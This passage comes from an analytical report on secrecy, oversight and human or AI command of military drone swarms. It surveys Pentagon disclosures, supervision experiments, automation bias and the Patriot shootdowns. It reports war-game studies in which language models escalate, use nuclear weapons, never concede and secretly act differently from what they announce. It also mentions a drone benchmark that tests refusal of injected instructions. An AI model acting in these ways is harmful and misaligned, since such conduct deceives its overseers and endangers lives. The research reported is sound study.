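People who know about a weapon can object to it. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter asking the UN to ban autonomous weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government does not support a ban, and a well-documented American weapon would give the ban's advocates something specific to argue about.

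Suppliers can resist too, as Google did when it left the swarm contest after an ethics review. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. A government that relies on commercial AI companies has a stronger motive for secrecy than one with its own laboratories, because the companies' staff can resign and their other customers can learn about the work from the news.

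These episodes show that publicity can harm a programme, but not that officials have hidden one to avoid that harm. An official who had done so would be unlikely to write it down. Avoiding publicity is also the hardest reason for secrecy to defend in a democracy, because it protects the programme from citizens rather than from an enemy.

### Reasons to reveal

A weapon can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter any nuclear attack but delays announcing it. Similarly, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US Navy didn't know that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, so the torpedo didn't deter the Navy from dropping small explosive charges to force the submarine to the surface.

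Revealing a weapon can also make a rival waste money. War on the Rocks cites as successful examples two stealth aircraft that the United States unveiled late in the Cold War, the B-2 bomber and the F-117 attack aircraft. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argues that the Pentagon has yet to adapt to this kind of competition, while China and Russia already choose carefully which capabilities to show. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* says a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

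A state that reveals a weapon to frighten a rival has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Such disclosures are therefore poor evidence of what a swarm can do, though they do show what the state wants its rival to believe.

The need for funding is the other main reason to disclose a programme. In its 2027 budget, the Trump administration asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Legislators are unlikely to multiply a budget by more than 240 without hearing what it is for. Large secret budgets are still possible, at least in wartime. While building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the Roosevelt administration often hid from Congress where the Manhattan Project's money was going.

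### What the Pentagon has announced and withheld

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to keep pace with China by fielding thousands of autonomous vehicles within two years, which she described as "small, smart, cheap, and many". The announcement gave China a number to worry about, which is consistent with Green and Long's theory. Three months later, the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the details were still vague and the funding uncertain. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

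The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, has disclosed more about its funding than about the autonomy of its weapons. The $55 billion budget request does not show what share would buy weapons that choose their own targets. The orchestrator prize has a published purse and purpose but no published results so far. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had some.

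If Green and Long are right, we would expect this pattern, in which officials publicise the scale and hide the workings. But the Pentagon may also be protecting companies' trade secrets, or it may have few results to publish. A government can be secretive about how little it has, as Britain was in the 1930s.

The AI strategy of January 2026 contains the clearest official sign of classified AI initiatives. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* publicised the seven pace-setting projects. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) also mentions "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes", one of which the department sent separately. It directs that these initiatives "will also be accelerated", and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer is to track them along with the public ones.

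That sentence shows that secret AI initiatives exist and that the department wants them to move faster, but it omits their number, cost and subject. The annex could cover an AI commander for a thousand drones or only software for sorting intercepted phone calls, so the sentence does not prove that a secret swarm exists.

The Pentagon can also withhold a document without classifying it. In April 2026 it approved an unclassified new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. It didn't announce the change, and the only version available to the public dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters saw the new version and described it in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine includes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions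 with human monitoring", and a warning that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But the public heard only the reassurance until a reporter obtained the document. A rival would probably struggle to build a countermeasure from a general forecast about who will start an action, so the strongest argument for secrecy does little to justify withholding that forecast.

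### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on three matters tied to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The defence secretary must explain any change in the directive to the defence committees within 30 days. The U.S. Congress's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, also requires the secretary to list each year until 2029 the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, are reviewing, have turned down or have excused from review.

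U.S. officials can waive requirements of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need". *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision passed by Congress, requires the department to notify congressional committees of each waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

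These powers are useful because a committee that finds the same weapon on the waiver list two years in a row can ask why the emergency has lasted so long. The annual report must also be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review and with what outcome. Almost three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that officials had confirmed nothing in public.

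The lists also leave out some systems. According to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes. A swarm could therefore fly in trials for years without appearing on any list. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The reporting laws don't settle whether an orchestrator counts as part of a weapon or as office software, and the answer could matter a good deal.

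The lists also depend on a policy that the Pentagon writes. The reporting laws apply to the directive "or any successor", so if the revision the president ordered in June 2026 requires fewer reviews, the lists will get shorter without a vote in Congress. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that month to ask what safeguards would accompany a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

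None of the three duties covers accidents or test results, so Congress can learn that officials approved a swarm without learning that it once failed to respond to a recall order. A 2026 defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### How secrecy can weaken control

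At its simplest, secrecy means that fewer people look for mistakes. Even projects that auditors may discuss in public receive little scrutiny. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the replies of one official from each of the 10 projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is more encouraging because teams are supposed to find them.

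In 2023, the office that helps staff apply those principles had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the other posts. Secrecy didn't cause this shortage, but a shortage of reviewers is likely to hurt classified projects more, because fewer people are both qualified and cleared to review them. Ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are not enough to show how common the problems are.

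Secrecy also divides knowledge among the people who remain. Programmes commonly give each team only the information it needs, which limits what a spy can steal. Green and Long note that very few people know all of a country's secret capabilities. This division creates technical as well as political problems for a swarm. Separate teams might write the two sensible rules that together send the captain's drones into range of a jammer. Each team can test its own rule and find nothing wrong, because only someone who knows both rules can see the danger. The captain may not know either rule, just as the operators of the Chernobyl reactor did not know about a flaw that the Soviet authorities had kept from them.

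Secrecy can also keep warnings from reaching others who use the same system. Suppose a secret unit and an ordinary brigade both buy the captain's orchestrator, and during a classified trial the unit's drones ignore an order to return. The brigade's drones have the same flaw, but the engineers who found it may not be free to tell the brigade or even to reveal that the trial took place. Civil aviation became safer partly because airlines and manufacturers learn from one another's crashes. When programmes are secret, engineers have to rediscover faults that others have already found, and rediscovering a fault in a weapon may kill someone.

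Outsiders can't check a secret evaluation. If a developer announces that its swarm obeyed 99 per cent of recall orders, an independent engineer would want to know how many orders there were, whether anyone was jamming the radio, and what the drones did in the remaining 1 per cent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that a secret programme would receive too little civilian assessment, and that decision makers would then overestimate what the weapons can do. A general who overestimates a swarm's reliability will give it more freedom. He may also be the last to learn of his mistake, because the people briefing him depend on the programme's budget.

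These are ways secrecy could contribute to a disaster. No public record links a swarm accident to secrecy, but secrecy would also make such a record hard to obtain.

### Effects on AI research

Secrecy could also spread from the weapons to the science behind them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that as autonomous weapons become central to defence, governments will treat machine learning as they once treated nuclear physics. They expect censorship of civilian papers, visa limits for foreign researchers, less international collaboration and compartmentalised knowledge. When they wrote, the United States had already barred some Chinese researchers, and it had blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons.

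The paper argues that such measures would not even achieve their own aims, because the knowledge and much of the code have already spread around the world. Access to advanced chips is not a bottleneck either. The V-Bat, a drone with swarming abilities, runs its autonomy software on a module that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. As a warning, the paper cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled in the early Cold War and who went on to found the Chinese rocket programme. It suggests that governments instead protect trained military models and military data, and leave basic research open.

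The argument about chips is stronger for drones than for the software that commands them. A large AI model that plans for a whole swarm may need far more computing power than any drone carries, so export controls could slow a country's work on such a model. The paper is also a forecast from 2024, based on a few restrictions and an analogy with nuclear science. Its concern still matters for control, because university researchers have studied robot swarms for decades, and if governments restrict what they can publish, fewer people outside the programmes will be able to recognise a dangerous design.

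### Secret review and the case of nuclear weapons

Defenders of secret programmes can answer that oversight doesn't have to be public. A government can give inspectors security clearances, let them read the code and attend the trials, and forbid them to publish what they find. Nuclear weapons programmes are the obvious test case, because few programmes have been more secret or risked worse accidents.

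The record partly supports the defenders of secrecy. No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and the weapons laboratories employed engineers who worked solely on safety. Secret work can evidently also receive serious outside review. In 1990, three physicists with access to the secrets, led by Sidney Drell, reviewed the arsenal for a House committee, recommended improvements and published an unclassified report.

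In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public could not read his assessment until 2013. The accident was assessed honestly inside the programme, but the people who lived under the flight path had no way to press for faster repairs.

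Swarms would also be harder to review in this way. A nuclear weapon's design rarely changes, and its main safety question, whether it will stay inert in a crash or a fire, is fairly stable. A swarm's behaviour depends on an enemy who is trying to confuse it, and its software may change every week, which is too often for a clearance process that takes months.

Secret review could still work if the reviewers see the failures as well as the successes, can stop a deployment, and don't report to the programme's managers. Coe and Vaynman point out that two rival states could in principle escape their dilemma through a third party that reveals only whether each is complying. In practice, each must trust that the monitor is impartial and that the other side's spies haven't infiltrated it, as US spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. A legislature and its own armed forces should find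 such a monitor easier to trust. Cleared inspectors could jam a swarm in a trial, order it home and tell Congress only whether it came back. This would give an enemy about as much information as the missile sensor gave the Soviet Union. With seven of the ten posts in its responsible AI office vacant, the Pentagon seems some way from such a system, at least for AI in general.

### The size of the hidden part

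Public records cannot show how much military work on AI-commanded swarms is hidden. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, a figure that excludes classified ones. The annex to the 2026 strategy proves that some work is hidden, but not how much.

When a military programme is secret, outsiders may wrongly assume the worst. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies concluded that the country was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence didn't trouble the analysts because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

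## Experiments with human supervisors and with AI models as commanders

Despite the secrecy, researchers have published experiments that bear on the command of swarms. Some measure how many machines one person can supervise and how readily people accept a machine's advice. Others put AI models in command of either an invented country in a crisis or a few small drones. None of these experiments involved an armed swarm facing a real enemy, so the limits of each one matter nearly as much as its findings.

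### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time the fan-out. The usual formula, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* sets out, is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working well again. If a drone can search by itself for 100 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the captain's attention, she can handle 11 drones, because she has time to attend to ten others while one works alone.

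An engineer can raise the fan-out by building drones that need attention less often or an interface that takes less time to use. Doubling the neglect time to 200 seconds would raise the captain's limit to 21, and so would halving the interaction time to 5 seconds.

The formula oversimplifies the supervisor's job because it assumes that drones need help one at a time, when four might get lost in the same smoke. It also leaves out the seconds she spends remembering what a drone was doing when she turns back to it. *Predicting Controller Capacity* adds that a person's limit depends on both the number of vehicles and what each one has to do.

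Interaction time is also difficult to measure, because operators spend much of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the fan-out and how long the robots stay active, and calculate the operator's effort from those. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) proposed a model and reported that it is more accurate than those based on neglect time. Goodrich, who helped introduce neglect time, is a co-author.

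Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies too much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour for a single figure to be practical. Their experiment tested the effect of changing the swarm's size. They showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participants had to name its colour.

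Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But people did worse when the swarm grew by eight than when its size stayed the same, and better when it shrank by eight. Several participants said sudden increases made them stressed or panicked. If this carries over to the field, the captain would be most likely to lose track of her swarm just after reinforcements arrive.

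The experiment's result may not carry over very well to real operations. The participants were members of the public who had watched a five-minute instructional video, and a real system could report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the experiment didn't cover.

### One commander and a hundred robots

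The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested much larger swarms in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). About every six months, its teams took ground robots and drones to mock towns on military training ranges. One team wanted to know whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Another team, under Raytheon BBN, intended to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise. Its entire fleet had 183 vehicles (44 ground robots and 139 drones), according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

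Julie Adams, an Oregon State University roboticist on the Raytheon team, used that November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell to measure the strain on the commander. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two trained commanders who worked in shifts. Each wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model, with symbols for the vehicles.

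The commander either loaded a plan that the team had prepared before the mission or picked a tactic, such as watching a building. A central program then chose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, and the commander didn't steer any of them. A drone with a low battery could call up its own replacement. In terms of the fan-out formula, the vehicles had a long neglect time, and one interaction could direct many of them at once.

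The team used sensors to estimate the cognitive, physical, auditory and speech components of workload, and a separate model to estimate the visual component. An algorithm combined all five into a running estimate of overall workload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent counted as overload, and the commanders completed their missions. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their paper's title.

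In an interview, Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that the overload typically came in spells of three to five minutes during very stressful situations. One such situation was a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. Workload also rose while a commander was adjusting a tactic, but launching a prepared plan hardly changed it. The commanders therefore had the least attention to spare when conditions were worst and the plan no longer fitted, which is also when a commander in a battle would have the most to decide.

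The evidence comes from only two commanders, both from the team that built the system, and Adams was evaluating an interface she had helped develop. The interface was also designed for a commander with fast, reliable links to the battlefield, although individual vehicles did lose contact behind buildings.

A more serious limit for weapons is that printed square codes, fixed to walls and boxes, stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, bombs and other objects. A drone read the code and software looked it up in a table, so neither the drone nor the commander had to work out whether someone was a fighter. The exercise is good evidence that one person can send a hundred machines to the right places, but it didn't test whether that person could judge what the machines find there.

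### The arithmetic of approving attacks

One order can move fifty drones, but if a person has to review every target, fifty engagement decisions take fifty times as long as one. In an illustrative force of 1,000 weapons, each weapon needs one engagement decision every 10 minutes. At 20 seconds a decision, this creates 20,000 seconds of work every 600 seconds, enough to keep about 33 reviewers constantly busy. The fan-out formula gives the same result. Each weapon goes 580 seconds without attention and then needs 20, so one reviewer can handle 30 weapons, and 1,000 weapons need about 33 reviewers.

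An army that can afford 1,000 weapons can afford 33 reviewers, but it needs more than that because people take breaks. If reviewers spend 70 per cent of a shift making decisions, the force needs 48 on duty at any moment and 144 to cover three shifts. Targets also tend to appear together, and if 200 of the drones reach an enemy column in the same minute, answering them within that minute takes about 67 people.

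The total depends most on the assumed 20 seconds per decision. That is long enough to compare a shape under netting with a picture of a launcher, but hardly long enough to ask whether anyone has seen farm workers nearby. At two minutes per decision, the force would need 200 reviewers working without a break. One person approving everything would have 0.6 seconds for each decision.

The captain can manage her swarm because it is small. With ten armed drones and the same rate of decisions, she would spend a third of her time on approvals, though she would still have the other thirty drones to think about. Having a person judge each target becomes difficult when a military also wants the large numbers of drones that make swarms attractive.

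A reviewer could approve a whole formation at once, which saves time if the formation contains nothing but targets. The force could also put its people "on the loop", where they monitor attacks and can intervene, instead of having them approve each one. Either change would require fewer reviewers, because people would examine less of each attack. All of these calculations also assume that the pictures arrive, which they won't if the enemy is jamming the link.

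### Trust in a machine's advice

A reviewer who has time to look may still approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on an automated system automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that people with this bias may follow the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. They argue that it erodes a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and their case studies include air-defence crews who trusted an automated system.

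*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting, with 9,000 participants in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants an identification task and varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

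Horowitz and Kahn found a nonlinear relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their trust in it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

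For the captain's brigade, this suggests that a short course on the new targeting software could make reviewers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The experiment doesn't prove that, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't train anyone. They compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and their participants were ordinary adults answering a survey. A trained crew might be more sceptical if they had seen the system fail in exercises, or less sceptical if they had seen it succeed many times.

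A hypothetical error rate shows why the second possibility is a concern. The force of 1,000 weapons produces 6,000 engagement decisions an hour, so if the software is right 99 per cent of the time, 60 of its recommendations each hour are wrong. A single reviewer sees 180 recommendations in that hour, and on average fewer than two of them are wrong. Because nearly all of them are correct, agreeing quickly is a sensible habit most of the time. If the reviewers together catch half of the mistakes, 30 wrong attacks still go ahead every hour.

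### AI models in simulated crises

Replacing the human commander with an AI model would remove the problem of tired reviewers, but it raises the question of how the model would use its authority. Researchers have mostly studied this through war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented nations that could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five tended to escalate at first and most occasionally took violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

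Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced would know that this was an accident.

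The models played 21 games and 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or took similar steps, and many games went further:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on small samples. Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself, so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single case. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two cases. The model ordered a large but limited nuclear campaign in one and a final warning in the other, and the accident rule turned both into a full exchange. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

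In 21 games, no model made any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. Threats were not very effective, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a time limit it used them every time and won 75 per cent of those games. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time frame may be dangerously aggressive under another, so safety tests need to vary the deadline. He concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories, because no scenario was run both with and without a time limit.

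This finding is probably the most useful one for swarms, because their orders can have deadlines, as in "Keep the launchers quiet until dawn." A developer might test an AI planner on hundreds of open-ended missions and find it cautious, but never learn how it behaves just before the deadline when one launcher is still firing.

Payne offers two explanations for the missing concessions: training may have made the models unable to back down, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design could also be part of the explanation. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of which was "unpredictable". Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", repeatedly cited its reputation for unpredictability as a reason for its moves. Some scenarios described a rising power whose opportunity might not come again. A model that plays a reckless leader in such a scenario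 may be following its instructions closely.

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders could die in the wars they started, while a model faces no consequences for losing. His tournament had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

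*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August, addresses this problem of wording. It runs each scenario repeatedly, shuffles the order of the possible answers, adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, and replaces invented states with real ones. If an answer reflects a stable tendency in the model, it should change little across these versions. This is a better test than 21 games, each with its own story, but a model answering set questions doesn't face the consequences of its previous move, as Payne's models did.

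There are strong reasons to be cautious about what such experiments show. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour reflects its training data, design and prompts, and recommends using these games to generate hypotheses, not to replace history or experiments with people. But prompts can't fully excuse an AI commander's behaviour, because a military would have to write prompts too. If a few sentences about a leader's temperament can change how readily a model escalates, whoever writes an AI commander's instructions is making a decision about the use of force, perhaps without realising it.

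Heads of state also face different choices from the captain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to her job, because it has models make targeting decisions in a simulated conflict and assesses the legal and moral risk of those decisions. The scenarios are meant to be realistic because an abstract game can affect how much moral judgement enters a decision. If so, a model that picks "limited strikes" from Payne's list might choose differently if it had to name the village it would strike.

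### Language models in charge of drones

War games test judgement but not the ability to direct machines. Engineers have tested that ability, and on easy tasks the models do very well. In *SkySim* (2026), a Gemini model turned orders such as "Form a circle with a radius of 2 meters" into a position for each of 3, 10 or 30 simulated drones. It got every circle, sphere and grid right, while a separate program kept the drones from colliding. With 30 drones, the model needed about 50 seconds to produce a plan. That is fine for a display but slow for a search in which the target can drive away.

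Finding and reaching an object is harder. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), which used small open models and a single drone, the best combination completed 40 per cent of its missions. In some of the failed missions, the software recognised the object and gave valid commands, but the distances were slightly off, so the drone stopped short of the object or flew past it.

Two tests from 2026 show that results depend heavily on how researchers measure success. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) has various models manage ten simulated drones and repeats each mission ten times from identical conditions. Any difference between runs must therefore come from the language model, so the test can show whether a model handles the same order consistently. The drawback is that the weather is always clear and stable.

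*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) judges each mission by the flight data and ignores the model's own report, which is sensible because a recalled swarm might report a return that never happened. In one mission the system has to prevent a dangerous flight, and in another the model has to refuse an instruction that someone has slipped into its input. The main score for the dangerous flight gives credit if either the model or the software around it prevents the accident. That suits a buyer who wants a safe product, but a careless model can score well if the software around it is good. Each model had only five trials, and the paper warns against using the results as a ranking.

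The most detailed test so far comes from a drone team at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a camera view and a choice of four actions: fly towards a point, turn, stop to think, or declare that the drone has arrived. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64 per cent of its runs with one simulated drone.

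They then tested two ways for a model to control four drones. In one, the model controlled all four directly. In the other, it acted as a commander and wrote an order for each drone, such as to go to a particular sign and read it, while a separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model made for robots, flew each drone. This is a small version of the hierarchy that Scharre described. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50 per cent of runs when it controlled the drones directly and in 93 per cent as commander. The success rate rose from 47 to 87 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and from 13 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.

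Speed explains much of the gain for the large models. A large model that had to decide for all four drones could move the fleet only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 when the drones had their own pilots. Some smaller models failed in a way that resembles a common fault. Qwen3.5-27B sent all four drones the same point and distance in 75 per cent of its movement commands, even though each drone faced a different scene.

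In the hardest task, the drones had to find three signs with numbers on them, and the commander had to add the numbers and send a drone into the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, and no other model exceeded 40 per cent. Models' scores on general tests of vision and instruction-following correlated closely with how well they commanded. A very small model trained specifically on drone flight became a much better pilot, but as a commander it succeeded in only one of 30 runs. A military that wants an AI commander would therefore have a reason to prefer the large commercial models, even if it can build its own software for flying.

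Park and colleagues also repeated the number task with two real drones. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six flights, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. Of the nine failures, five happened because the drones never found and read all three numbers, and three because the system misread a number or added wrongly. A supervisor would find it hard to catch a misread number or a wrong sum, because the order to the drone looks normal and she would have to read the signs and do the sum herself to see that it names the wrong place.

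The large models had even more trouble with moving targets outside the simulator, because the video link delayed every decision. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in none of its ten real flights after a moving target, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in two of ten. The small model trained for flight, which answers in 0.6 seconds, succeeded in five of ten. No enemy was opposing the drones or jamming their signals, but their own Wi-Fi signals interfered with one another when the team tried to fly more than two. In the simulator, the outdoor targets moved at 0.3 metres a second, roughly a fifth of walking pace.

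The benchmark's scoring suits a search better than an attack. In one four-drone task, the drones look for a car with a particular number plate among four similar cars. The run counts as a success if any drone declares arrival at the right car, even if others declare arrival at the wrong ones. An evaluation of armed drones would have to count those errors too. In the number task, some of the weaker commanders reached the right corridor by chance, without working out the correct total, and those runs also count as successes.

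## What accident investigations found about warnings set aside

Benchmarks of this kind test a system before anyone depends on it, but accident investigators sometimes find that someone had noticed the fault years before the accident. This happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and with the Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

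### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*. The ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the RAF's board of inquiry listed.

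Patriot's computer classifies each radar track by signs such as how the object flies and whether it answers an electronic identity check, IFF (identification friend or foe). One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The criteria for that category drew on many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them when it didn't answer the identity check. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

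The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but hadn't focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

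The identity check failed because of problems with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and its crew received no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

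The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and listed those rules among the contributory factors.

### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how it happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and helped the Army study the shootdowns afterwards.

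Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. (The British summary describes the Tornado crew as launching the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, so it isn't entirely clear how much the Tornado crew did themselves.)

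After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order had the effect of an order to fire. The launched missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and locked onto the F/A-18.

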